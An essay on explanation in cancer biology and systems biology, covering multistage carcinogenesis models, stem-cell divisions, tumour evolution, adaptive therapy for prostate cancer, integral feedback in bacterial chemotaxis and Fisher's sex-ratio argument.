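Between the ages of about 25 and 74, the death rate from many cancers rises roughly as the sixth power of age. In 1953 C. O. Nordling proposed that this is because a cell becomes cancerous only after seven mutations. Armitage and Doll developed the idea in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* (1954) and tested it on deaths from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. They didn't assume that the changes were mutations, because the mathematics is the same for any change that is rare, distinct and permanent.

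Suppose that a cell needs *k* such changes in a fixed order, and that each happens at a small constant rate *u* per year.

1. The chance that a particular change has happened by age *t* is 1 − e^(−*ut*), which is very close to *ut* when *ut* is small. At a rate of one in a thousand per year, for example, the chance after 50 years is 4.9 per cent, and *ut* is 5 per cent.
2. The chance that *k* − 1 particular changes have all happened is therefore about (*ut*)^(*k*−1). Only one of their possible orders leads to cancer, so we divide by the number of orders, (*k* − 1)!.
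3. A cell that has had *k* − 1 changes undergoes the last one at rate *u*. The rate at which a cell becomes cancerous at age *t* is therefore about *u*^*k* *t*^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!.
4. For a tissue with *N* cells, we multiply by *N*.

Only *t* changes as a person gets older, so incidence (the rate of new cases) grows as *t*^(*k*−1). If *k* is 7, doubling the age from 35 to 70 multiplies incidence by 2⁶, or 64. If *k* were 2, incidence would only double. Real curves bend away from this formula at older ages. *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression* reports that incidence generally peaks at around 80. Armitage and Doll left out deaths after 74 because they thought those data were unreliable.

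On a graph of the logarithm of incidence against the logarithm of age, the formula gives a straight line with a slope of *k* − 1. For cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas in both sexes, and of the oesophagus in men, the slopes ranged from 4.97 to 6.48, which suggests six or seven changes. Cancers of the lung, breast, prostate and several other organs did not follow the line. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes that vary over a lifetime or between generations, such as hormones and smoking. They checked this explanation for lung cancer, where death rates among the old were lower than the formula predicts. The oldest people belonged to generations that smoked less, and the shortfall disappeared when Armitage and Doll compared people born in the same years.

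The model also helps explain why the timing of an intervention matters. Circumcision soon after birth prevents almost all cancers of the penis, but circumcision in adulthood hardly helps. Armitage and Doll supposed that the first of seven changes can happen only while the foreskin is present. If so, a man circumcised at age *a* has, at age *t*, a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*/*t*)⁶ of an uncircumcised man's risk. For a man of 53 circumcised halfway through his life, this is 1 − (½)⁶, or 98 per cent. Data on patients circumcised between 17 and 35 gave 96 per cent, though there were so few patients that Armitage and Doll thought the close agreement must be largely coincidence. Still, the reasoning explains why removing a cause of an early step does little good once that step has had decades to occur.

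### The same curve from two steps

Armitage and Doll warned that their results did not prove that cancer takes seven steps. Fewer steps would be enough if one of them became more frequent with age. Deaths from strokes, coronary thrombosis and stomach ulcers rise with age in a similar way, and it seemed unlikely that all these diseases have the same kind of mechanism. Researchers have since applied the multistep model to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, though *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* argues that the model is incompatible with the data.

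Three years later, Armitage and Doll (1957) proposed an alternative to their own model in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution*. Experiments at the time gave no direct evidence of more than two stages, so they asked whether two could be enough. In the new model, the first change makes a cell multiply slightly faster than its neighbours. Its descendants form a growing clone, and cancer begins when any one of them undergoes a second change. The risk rises steeply because the number of cells that could undergo the second change keeps growing.

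If the clone grows at a rate *g*, incidence at age *t* is proportional to 1 − exp[−*b*(e^(*gt*) − 1)], where *b* is the rate of the second change divided by *g*. Armitage and Doll's estimates of *g* averaged 0.13 a year, which doubles a clone about every five years, and for several cancers they set *b* at 1/10,000. With these two values, the formula gives almost the same curve as seven steps without growth:

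| Age | Incidence relative to age 40, seven steps | Incidence relative to age 40, two steps and a growing clone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 11 | 12 |
| 70 | 29 | 33 |

The biggest proportional difference is at age 30, when deaths are rare and death rates are least certain. Even if the two-step model is right, Armitage and Doll could use the curve to estimate only the product of the two changes' rates. If the first change were ten times as frequent and the second a tenth as frequent, incidence would hardly alter over most of the age range.

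Other evidence can help choose between models that fit the same curve. An earlier theory held that six or seven cancer cells must come together before they can grow. It fit the curve, but it also implied that incidence should rise with the fifth or sixth power of carcinogen dose. In experiments, incidence rose roughly in proportion to the dose, so Armitage and Doll rejected the theory in its simple form.

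Measured mutation rates provide another test of these models. Little (2010), in *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution*, reports that Suresh Moolgavkar and Georg Luebeck fitted several models to rates of colon cancer. Models with five or six steps and no clonal growth fitted well but required mutation rates at least a hundred times higher than those measured. A two-step model with clonal growth also fitted well, but required rates at least a hundred times lower than those measured. A three-step model with growth came closer to the measurements. Little notes that the high rates may be less of a problem than they seem, because a "step" might be the failure of any one of several genes, while experimenters measure mutations in one gene at a time.

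Estimates of the number of steps still vary. *Mathematical bridge between epidemiological and molecular data on cancer and beyond* uses data from 124 populations to infer three or four steps on average for most of the 21 cancer types it covers. In *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, Yasui and Liu (2025) found little reason to prefer seven steps to ten or thirteen.

### The risk of a population and the risk of a person

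Yasui and Liu also question whether each person's risk follows the population curve. They examined American records of more than 140,000 people with cancer in one kidney, 2,316 of whom later developed it in the other. The yearly risk of a second cancer stayed constant for decades, whatever the age at first diagnosis. If a person's risk rose as the sixth power of age, someone first diagnosed at 45 would face about nine times the yearly risk by 65, since (65/45)⁶ is about 9. Earlier studies had found the same constant risk in the second breast of women with breast cancer, and in their twin sisters and other female relatives.

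Yasui and Liu propose that each person's risk rises for a time and then levels off, and that it levels off sooner in people who are more prone to the cancer. The population's risk keeps rising because more people reach the plateau. If 1 per cent of people have reached it by age 50 and 10 per cent by 70, incidence will be much higher at 70 than at 50, even if each person's yearly risk stays constant once they reach the plateau.

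In the multistep model, a constant risk means that many cells are one step away from cancer and that their number has stopped growing. Yasui and Liu suggest that this happens when a few successful clones fill the available space. Data on people who quit smoking provide some support for a single remaining step. Their risk of lung cancer rises with about the fourth power of the years they spend smoking, then stays roughly constant after they quit. Yasui and Liu infer that the last step doesn't depend on the mutagens in smoke and may not be a mutation. This conclusion is more speculative than the plateau itself, because a mutation could arise without smoke.

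The multistep model explains why cancer is so much more common in old age. In the model, cancer requires several rare events in succession, which take time. We would still need this reasoning if we had a full list of the mutations in every tumour. The list would not include how often each mutation arises or how many cells are at risk, and even with those numbers, we would need a calculation like Armitage and Doll's to work out how cancer incidence rises with age.

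A mechanist can accept all this and call the model a mechanism schema, like DNA → RNA → protein. That seems fair, since the model consists of cells and the changes they go through. But several schemas fit the curve, so a good fit doesn't show which one is true. A successful intervention wouldn't necessarily show this either. Giving up smoking prevents cancers under both the seven-step and two-step models, as does almost any other way of preventing an early change.

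### Stem-cell divisions and bad luck

In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein made a similar argument about why cancer is more common in some tissues than in others. A cell can make mistakes each time it copies its DNA, so a tissue whose stem cells divide more often should accumulate more mutations. They compared tissues and concluded that cancer risk rises with the number of stem-cell divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their claim as saying that cancer risk is "mostly a matter of bad luck".

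A correlation between tissues can't support that claim by itself. Suppose that the lifetime risks in three tissues are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent, and that the tissues with more stem-cell divisions have the higher risks. If everyone is then exposed to a carcinogen that makes every risk ten times as high, the risks become 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. They correlate with the number of divisions just as well as before, yet nine-tenths of the cancers now have an avoidable cause. The number of divisions may explain why one tissue has more cancers than another, without explaining how many cancers there are or why one person gets cancer and another doesn't.

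The total number of divisions in a tissue is also an odd quantity to use if cancer takes several steps. The chance that one cell has gone through *k* successive changes by age *t* is proportional to *t*^*k*, by the same reasoning as in the age model (*Cancer Evolution*). If the changes are copying errors, we can count divisions instead of years. A tissue with *N* stem cells that each divide *D* times then has a lifetime risk proportional to *N* × *D*^*k*. Doubling either *N* or *D* doubles the total number of divisions, but doubling *N* only doubles the risk, while doubling *D* multiplies it by 2^*k*, which is 64 when *k* is 6.

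*Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* uses the multistage model to study how cancer risk varies with the number of divisions per stem cell. This comparison would be misleading if tissues whose stem cells divide more often needed fewer mutations to become cancerous. The paper argues that they more likely need more, because a tissue would be too dangerous to an animal if its stem cells divided rapidly and a single mutation caused cancer. It also found no correlation between stem-cell proliferation and the cancer risks from radiation or smoking. Copying errors might still account for much of the difference in cancer risk between tissues in people exposed to neither.

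In 1975 John Cairns proposed that tissues are organised to prevent cancer. A few well-protected stem cells produce all the others, and most dividing cells are soon shed or die, taking their mutations with them. If he was right, natural selection has influenced how many stem cells a tissue has and how often they divide, which is another reason not to treat the number of divisions as mere luck.

The philosopher Anya Plutynski has argued that unclear concepts on both sides have held back this debate. An experiment would help more than another comparison between organs, because organs also differ in their hormones, infections and exposure to carcinogens. The ideal experiment would change only how often the stem cells in one tissue divide. This is hard because the usual ways of making cells divide faster, such as irritating the tissue, also cause inflammation. Stem-cell division is a plausible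 cause of the differences in cancer risk between tissues, with a known mechanism (copying errors), but we can't tell from the correlation how much of the difference it explains.

### Chance and selection inside a tumour

The number of stem cells also affects how a tumour evolves. When one clone of tumour cells displaces the others, and a descendant with a further mutation then displaces it, biologists tend to assume that each mutation helped its cell to multiply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne-Marie Lyne and colleagues used a mathematical model in 2021 to argue that this inference is safe only if enough stem cells contribute to the tumour. If there are few, a clone can take over by chance.

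In the Moran model, a standard tool of population genetics, a mutation's chance of spreading depends on the size of the population as well as on the mutation's effect on the cell. At each step, one random cell in a fixed population dies and another divides to replace it. If a new mutation makes a cell 10 per cent more likely to be the one that divides, the chance that its descendants eventually take over a population of *N* cells is (1 − 1/1.1)/(1 − 1/1.1^*N*). In a population of 1,000, this is about 9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a mutation that makes no difference. In a population of five, the chances are about 24 per cent and 20 per cent. A mutation that makes its cell 10 per cent less likely to divide has a 16 per cent chance of taking over a population of five, but almost no chance of taking over a population of 1,000.

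The same mutation, with the same effect on a cell, can have a very different chance of spreading depending on how many stem cells there are. A mechanist can treat population size as part of the tumour's organisation. But a complete record of which cells divided and died in one tumour would show only which clone took over. To learn that a clone with a harmful mutation could easily have taken over instead, we have to consider what would happen across many tumours of the same size, which we can do with the model.

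To apply a population model to a tumour, biologists need to know how many of its cells to count. If only rare cancer stem cells can sustain the tumour, the relevant population may be small even when the tumour has billions of cells. But if ordinary tumour cells can become stem-like, as some evidence suggests, that population may be much larger and selection more effective. It follows mathematically that selection is less effective in small populations, but whether this explains a particular tumour's history depends on molecular and cellular facts that the model takes as given.

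### Why drugs stop working

Drug resistance can be explained both by what happens inside a cell and by what happens between cells. Plutynski and Bertolaso (2018), in *What and How Do Cancer Systems Biologists Explain?*, discuss an example inside the cell. The ERBB receptors, a family of proteins that pass growth signals into cells, include the product of *EGFR*, the gene in the air-pollution study. The genes for these receptors arose by duplication, so the receptors' functions partly overlap. When a drug blocks the EGFR protein, other proteins can carry enough of the signal to keep the cell growing.

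Plutynski and Bertolaso think that a mechanism can describe what the receptors do, but that explaining why drugs against one of them tend to fail requires more general ideas about networks. Systems biologists, who study how large numbers of genes and proteins work together, have proposed that many networks in cells are *scale-free*, meaning that most parts have few connections and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Removing a random part usually does little harm, but removing several hubs can make the whole network fail. This might explain both why cancer isn't more common and why mutations in the same few genes turn up in so many tumours.

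They accept that much of this work is theoretical and difficult to confirm. Robert Weinberg has complained that systems biology has produced "few insights into cancer biology beyond those revealed by simple, homegrown intuition". The receptor example doesn't fully rebut this complaint, because "the cell has a backup" is an intuitive idea and a mechanist would include the backup in the mechanism anyway.

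Their discussion of small-cell lung cancer is more persuasive. In 2017 Akshata Udyavar and colleagues built a model of a network of 33 proteins that switch genes on and off. In simulations the network settled into stable patterns that matched known types of tumour cell, and also into a hybrid pattern. Experiments then confirmed that such hybrid cells exist. Sui Huang's theory that cancers are stable states of a gene network needs this kind of evidence, but the result supports the theory only in part, because it concerns the states available to cells that are already cancerous.

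Plutynski and Bertolaso conclude that systems biologists mostly ask different questions from molecular biologists, and that their answers supplement mechanisms without contradicting them. The examples support this modest defence of general models. A backup receptor helps to explain how a cell survives a drug, but not how long the surviving cells will take to fill the tumour, because that depends on the cells around them.

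### Competition as a treatment

Doctors usually give a cancer drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate until it stops working. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, argue that this can be a mistake, because killing all the sensitive cells frees the resistant ones from competition. Their model uses equations that ecologists developed for competing species. If a tumour has room for *K* cells, the resistant cells (*R*) grow at a rate proportional to

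1 − (*R* + *αS*)/*K*,

where *S* is the number of sensitive cells and *α* measures how strongly each of them holds back the resistant cells. Suppose that *K* is 10,000, *α* is 1.3, and the tumour has 7,000 sensitive cells and 100 resistant ones. The expression is then 1 − 9,200/10,000, or 0.08. If a drug kills every sensitive cell, it rises to 0.99, and the resistant cells multiply about twelve times as fast.

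*Adaptive therapy* is meant to prevent this by stopping treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. Zhang and colleagues tested it in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. The men took abiraterone, which blocks testosterone production, until their blood level of PSA, a protein that prostate cells release, fell by more than half. They then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its original level, and repeated the cycle.

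In an encouraging follow-up, *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who took the drug continuously.

| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
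| Still on treatment without progression | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy were also off the drug for 46 per cent of their time in the trial. But nobody assigned the men to the two groups at random. The researchers found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for men who qualified for the trial but had received standard treatment. Men who volunteer for an experimental schedule may be healthier or more closely monitored, and the trial's patients did have more frequent PSA tests. The two groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades before treatment, but groups this small could easily differ in ways nobody measured. The researchers acknowledged the lack of randomisation in *Response to Mistry*, a reply to a critic. Some of them have since tried the approach at an earlier stage of the disease, in *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher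 and colleagues, 2022).

An earlier trial did randomly assign men to continuous or intermittent hormone treatment, and neither proved superior over a median follow-up of 9.8 years. Zhang and colleagues think the intermittent schedule left too few sensitive cells to compete with resistant ones, because it began with eight months of continuous treatment and allowed a break only if PSA had fallen to a very low level. In their simulations, this schedule did no better than continuous treatment. Their explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the result was known. A trial that randomly assigned men to a short or long first course of treatment would test it much better.

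If such a trial succeeded, it would show that the schedule makes a difference, but not necessarily that competition is the reason. With less exposure to the drug, fewer cells might become resistant, or resistant cells might become sensitive again during the breaks. The 2022 study can't rule out these explanations because it estimated the numbers of the two kinds of cell from PSA, assuming that both release about the same amount, instead of counting them directly.

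The model also requires resistant cells to be at a disadvantage when there is no drug. Zhang and colleagues had no molecular data on how cells resist abiraterone, so they inferred this disadvantage from the fact that sensitive cells were in the majority before treatment. But resistant cells might have been rare because they had arisen recently. The timing of the simulated cycles was also unrealistic. Adaptive therapy used about 1 per cent of the standard dose in two simulated patients, while the first 11 real patients needed 47 per cent. The researchers attributed this difference to simulated cells responding immediately to changes in treatment, unlike real tumours.

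The approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't require knowing the molecular details. Cells can resist a drug in many ways, and earlier attempts to block particular mechanisms, such as the pumps that expel drugs from the cell, brought patients little or no benefit. If resistant cells nearly always compete less well than sensitive ones when the drug is absent, a doctor can exploit that disadvantage without knowing which kind of resistance the tumour has. Researchers would have to track both kinds of cell through several treatment cycles to find out whether competition explains the results, checking that the resistant cells decline relative to the sensitive ones when treatment stops.

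## Can a general principle explain a biological system whatever its parts?

Adaptive therapy relies on competition between cells, so in theory it could work regardless of how the resistant cells survive the drug. Two well-known principles apply more broadly, to organisms whose relevant parts have almost nothing in common. Integral feedback accounts for how a bacterium gets used to a chemical in its surroundings, and the biologist Ronald Fisher's sex-ratio argument accounts for why so many species produce about as many males as females. Both are good candidates for the explaining role, in which a general principle answers a why-question that a description of the mechanism does not.

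### How a bacterium gets used to a chemical

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken up by tumbles that point it in a new direction. Receptors on its surface detect attractive chemicals, such as certain sugars and amino acids. When the concentration of an attractant rises, the receptors become less active and the bacterium tumbles less, so it keeps going in the same direction. But the receptors soon return to their earlier level of activity, even if the attractant is still there. This return, called *adaptation*, lets the bacterium respond if the concentration rises again.

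Adaptation depends on small chemical tags, called methyl groups, that make the receptors more active. The enzyme CheR adds the tags, and the enzyme CheB removes them. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model in which CheR adds tags at a steady rate however active the receptors are, while CheB removes them only from active receptors. If CheR adds tags at rate *r* and CheB removes them at rate *bA*, where *A* is the receptors' activity, the number of tags stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*b*.

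The amount of attractant does not appear in this formula. Extra attractant lowers *A* at first, so CheB removes fewer tags than CheR adds. The tags build up until *A* returns to *r*/*b*.

Adaptation depends on CheB acting only on active receptors. If it removed tags from all receptors equally, the number of tags wouldn't depend on activity, and nothing would compensate for the attractant. The exact amounts of the enzymes matter less. Doubling the amount of CheR would raise the steady level of activity, but activity would still return to that level after the attractant is added. Uri Alon, Barkai, Leibler and a colleague confirmed in experiments that adaptation stays precise despite large changes in the amounts of these proteins.

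*Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that the Barkai–Leibler model has the structure of integral feedback, a standard engineering method.

### Why integral feedback works

Let *x* be the quantity to keep steady, with a target, or *set point*, of 1. Let *u* be a disturbance from outside and *z* the correction. Their rates of change are

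d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *z* − *x*

d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*x* − 1).

The disturbance pushes *x* up, the correction pushes it down, and *x* also decays by itself. The correction grows while *x* is above 1 and shrinks while *x* is below 1, at a speed that depends on *k*. Suppose *u* is 3 and then jumps to 5.

1. The correction stops changing only when *x* = 1.
2. If *x* = 1, it stays there only if *u* − *z* − 1 = 0. When *u* is 3, *z* must therefore be 2.
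3. Just after *u* jumps to 5, *x* is rising at a rate of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. It goes above 1, so *z* starts to grow.
4. The system can settle only when *x* is 1 again, and *z* is then 4.

It settles for any positive *k*, though *x* may swing above and below 1 first. The feedback is called "integral" because *z* adds up the error, *x* − 1, over time. Once the error is zero, the total stays at 4 and continues to cancel the larger disturbance.

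In *proportional* feedback, the correction depends only on the present value of *x*. An example is

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − 2*x* − *x*.

Here *x* settles at *u*/3, so it goes from 1 to about 1.67 when *u* goes from 3 to 5. A stronger correction reduces the shift but never removes it, because any extra correction requires an error to sustain it. If the correction is 2 when *x* is 1 and increases by *g* for each unit of error, *x* settles at 1 + 2/(1 + *g*) when *u* is 5. This is about 1.67 if *g* is 2, and 1.1 if *g* is 19.

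Engineers also use derivative feedback, which responds to how fast the error is changing. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), this too can reduce the effect of a disturbance without fully correcting the error. John Doyle, who worked on the 2000 paper, told the magazine that the proof is "an old theorem in control theory".

Integral feedback can also keep working when its own parts change. Suppose the correction becomes half as effective, so that d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *z*/2 − *x*. When *u* is 5, *x* still returns to 1, but *z* has to reach 8 instead of 4. This explains why adaptation can remain precise when protein amounts vary so much.

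The same principle can also apply to systems with completely different parts. *Robust homeostasis of cellular cholesterol* attributes the control of cholesterol in cells to a form of integral feedback, though this control does not involve CheR or CheB.

### When a cell needs integral feedback

Yi and colleagues also argued that some form of integral control is necessary for robust perfect adaptation, meaning an exact return to the set point without fine-tuning. Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, set out when this is true. In a stable linear system, the error disappears after every constant disturbance if and only if some combination of the system's variables adds up the error over time.

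The proof is short for a system with one internal variable, *s*. Let *w* be the disturbance and *y* the error, with

d*s*/d*t* = −*as* + *bw* and *y* = *cs* + *dw*.

1. For a constant *w*, *s* settles at *bw*/*a*, so the error settles at (*bc*/*a* + *d*)*w*.
2. This is zero for every *w* only if *d* = −*bc*/*a*.
3. Now define *z* as −(*c*/*a*)*s*. Its rate of change is *cs* − (*bc*/*a*)*w*, which is *cs* + *dw*, or *y*.

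So if the error always disappears, *z* must be adding it up. With matrices, the same argument works for any number of variables. Most biochemical systems are not linear, but Eduardo Sontag proved a similar result for many nonlinear systems under certain technical conditions.

The quantity that adds up the error doesn't have to be the amount of any one molecule, and Xiao and Doyle show that ordinary chemistry prevents a single molecule from adding it up exactly. A reaction can't remove molecules that aren't there, so removal has to slow down as they run out. In the first pair of equations, by contrast, *z* can keep falling below zero. Cells can come close if the enzyme that breaks down a molecule is working at full capacity, so that adding more of the molecule doesn't speed up its removal. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller* describes this as the general way to achieve integral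 feedback.

A cell can also use *incoherent feedforward*, in which a signal affects the output by two opposing routes. For example, a signal might make a cell produce two proteins, the second of which destroys the first. Doubling the signal doubles the production of the first protein but eventually also doubles the amount of the second, so the first returns to its old level. There is no obvious feedback loop, but Xiao and Doyle show that a weighted difference between the amounts of the two proteins rises whenever the first is below its set point and falls whenever it is above. This difference plays the role of *z*, although it is not a molecule that could be isolated.

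Earlier computer searches for networks that can adapt had covered only very small ones. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, proved that any network with robust perfect adaptation consists of modules that use either feedback or parallel routes whose effects cancel. If the same component receives the input and provides the output, there can't be parallel routes between the two, so the network has to use feedback. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* offers a proof that even modules with parallel routes need some negative feedback to keep the whole network stable.

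These results concern exact adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that exact adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. If so, cells don't strictly need integral feedback. Proportional feedback with a *g* of 199 brings *x* to within 1 per cent of its set point when *u* is 5, and an experimenter could easily miss an error that small.

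Real integral feedback may not be exact either. Growing cells dilute their contents, so suppose that *z* also decays slightly:

d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*x* − 1) − 0.01*kz*.

Then *x* settles at about 1.02 when *u* is 3 and 1.04 when *u* is 5. So precise adaptation alone isn't enough to tell whether a cell uses integral feedback or strong proportional feedback. The case for integral feedback in *E. coli* also depends on what biologists know about CheR and CheB.

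The parts matter in other ways too. According to *Protein–protein complexes can undermine ultrasensitivity-dependent biological adaptation*, proteins that bind to each other can interfere with one form of adaptation. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) point out in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have several versions of the *E. coli* chemotaxis proteins and more complicated pathways. Their feedback may therefore work differently. Biologists can also know that a bacterium returns to its set point without knowing how quickly it should do so. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that it was still unclear how the rate of adaptation affects a bacterium's performance. The principle holds for any parts that satisfy its equations, but biologists have to study the parts to find out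 whether they do.

### Why there are about as many males as females

Fisher's argument begins with the fact that every offspring of a sexual species has one mother and one father. The females of a generation therefore have the same total number of offspring as the males. In a population with 80 females, 20 males and 400 offspring, a female has 5 offspring on average and a male has 20. The averages change as the sex ratio does:

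| Females | Males | Offspring per female | Offspring per male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 6.7 |

When males are scarce, parents who have more sons have more grandchildren. At the averages in the first row, a parent with four daughters and one son can expect 40 grandchildren (4 × 5 + 20), while a parent with one daughter and four sons can expect 85. If the tendency to have sons is inherited, it will spread. Males then become more common and their advantage shrinks, until it disappears at an even ratio. If males are in the majority, daughters have the advantage for the same reason.

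The population moves toward an even sex ratio whether it starts with more males or more females, and whichever genes are responsible. In 1983 the philosopher Elliott Sober called this an *equilibrium explanation*. It shows that the ratio would have become even under many possible histories, so we don't need to know which one occurred.

An even sex ratio isn't necessarily good for the population. If each female can bear only five young, a population of 100 with 80 females can produce 400 young, while one with 50 females can produce only 250. A few males might be able to father all of them. Selection still favours an even ratio, because parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren.

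The argument depends on some conditions. If a son takes twice as much food and care to raise as a daughter, he has to give his parents twice as many grandchildren for raising him to be as worthwhile. The ratio then settles at two females for every male.

Males must also compete for mates with males from other families. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton pointed out that in some insects brothers mostly compete with one another to mate with their sisters. Suppose a mother has ten offspring who mate only among themselves, and each daughter has ten young. Five sons and five daughters would give her 50 grandchildren, but one son and nine daughters would give her 90. As this reasoning predicts, such species often have many more females than males.

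On Woodward's account, the resources needed to raise a son and the pattern of mating count as causes of the sex ratio, since changing either would change the ratio. So an explanation can leave out a particular population's history and still be causal.

Fisher's argument explains why species with very different ways of determining sex so often have roughly even sex ratios. The mechanism in a single species can't explain that pattern. In humans, about half of sperm carry an X chromosome and half a Y, which explains why about half of babies are boys, but in many turtles the temperature of the nest determines the sex of the young. Fisher's argument explains less about a species in which the ratio can't easily evolve. If no inherited differences affect the ratio, selection can't change it, and the chromosomes may be most of the explanation.

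### Structure, advantage and irrelevant details

Besides causal explanations, Ross describes three kinds that rely partly on mathematics. One explains a system's behaviour by its structure or by mathematical constraints, another explains a trait by its advantages, and the third explains why very different systems behave alike.

A classic structural explanation is Leonhard Euler's account of why nobody could cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. A walker passing through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number, so the walk was impossible whatever the bridges were made of.

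Philippe Huneman uses similar reasoning to explain why some ecosystems survive the random loss of species. Their food webs are scale-free, like the networks proposed for cells, so a random loss rarely removes one of the few hubs. Marc Lange stresses that some mathematical explanations show that an outcome is impossible, not merely that nothing happened to cause it. A biological example is the limit of 64 codons, the groups of three bases that specify amino acids. Four bases in three positions allow only 4 × 4 × 4 combinations.

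Sara Green and Nicholaos Jones argue that formal constraints can guide the search for mechanisms and also explain in their own right. Araujo and Liotta's result could do both. It suggests what to look for in a cell that adapts, and it explains why a network with neither kind of module can't have robust perfect adaptation.

Explanations by advantage usually combine mathematics with natural selection. Some cicadas emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. A predator that becomes common every four years would coincide with every emergence of a 12-year cicada, but would coincide with a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years. The arithmetic is certain, but whether such predators influenced the cicadas' evolution is a historical question. Ross lists Sober's account of the sex ratio as a candidate for this kind of explanation. The account fits a little awkwardly, because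 an even ratio need not be the best one for the population.

Robert Batterman wants to know why many different systems show the same pattern, which he distinguishes from the question of why one of them does. Ross's example is a type of nerve cell whose firing rate rises gradually from zero as the current into it increases. Such cells occur in many animals, and the mixture of channels in their membranes varies widely. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell derived a simple model of these cells. Detailed models of the cells reduce to it when mathematicians remove details in a way that preserves the pattern of firing. For Ross, this convergence explains why the cells behave alike.

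In 2014 Batterman and Collin Rice applied a similar account to Fisher's argument. They argue that an explanation based on such a *minimal model* has to show why the details it leaves out make no difference, and that accurately representing the important features of real populations is not enough.

In the bacterial and sex-ratio cases, the purely mathematical part is small. A running total stops changing only when nothing is being added to it. If two groups have the same total number of offspring, the smaller group has the higher average. Neither fact depends on experiment. But showing that a bacterium keeps such a total, or that the tendency to have sons is inherited, requires biological evidence.

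### Does a model have to describe parts?

In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement for models meant to explain how a mechanism works. At least some of the model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the mathematical relations between those variables must correspond to causal relations. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, stress that a model doesn't have to include every part. The requirement is meant to exclude models that only redescribe the phenomenon. The traditional example is the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep.

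An equation for the rise and fall of receptor activity that was merely fitted to the data would fail this test. Barkai and Leibler's model passes, because its variables represent real receptors, tags and enzymes. The incoherent feedforward example is less clear, because the quantity that adds up the error is a difference between two proteins. It seems better to apply the test to the two proteins, which are clearly parts, and treat the difference as a way of calculating what they will do. The difference could instead be called part of the mechanism's organisation, but if every mathematical combination of variables counts as organisation, the test excludes very little.

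Craver and Kaplan later argued that only relevant detail improves an explanation. In chemotaxis, what is relevant can depend on the question. The exact amount of CheR doesn't help explain why the receptors return to their earlier activity level rather than a different one, but it does help explain what that level is, because in Barkai and Leibler's model more CheR raises it.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) go further in defending abstract models. They argue that biologists can explain what a mechanism does by describing how its parts are causally connected, leaving out most of what is known about the parts themselves. On this view, integral feedback is an abstract description of a mechanism, much like DNA → RNA → protein. This account is convincing for the bacterial case. The receptors recover because their activity and the tags affect each other, and breaking this loop would stop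 the recovery.

Some philosophers think mechanists have stretched their view too far. In *Making mechanism interesting*, Rosenberg (2018) accuses them of "strategic vagueness" about where their requirements apply. He also thinks a strict version of Craver and Kaplan's requirement, which would call for describing the parts of every mechanism and then the parts of those parts, threatens to eliminate many of the general relationships biologists report. Ross cites John Dupré's related worry that "mechanism" could come to mean anything that explains something.

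Even in its broad sense, "mechanism" excludes curves that merely fit the data and explanations that only rename the effect, such as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". But if an abstract pattern of connections counts as a mechanism, the claim that biological explanations are mechanistic is less surprising.

### Whether regularities explain

Another objection, made by James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, is that mechanists must reject good explanations that mention only a regularity, such as the ideal gas law. This law relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas without mentioning how its molecules move. Siegel and Craver reply that whether the law explains something depends on the question. If someone heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the law helps to explain why it popped. But it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated,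 because that is what the law describes.

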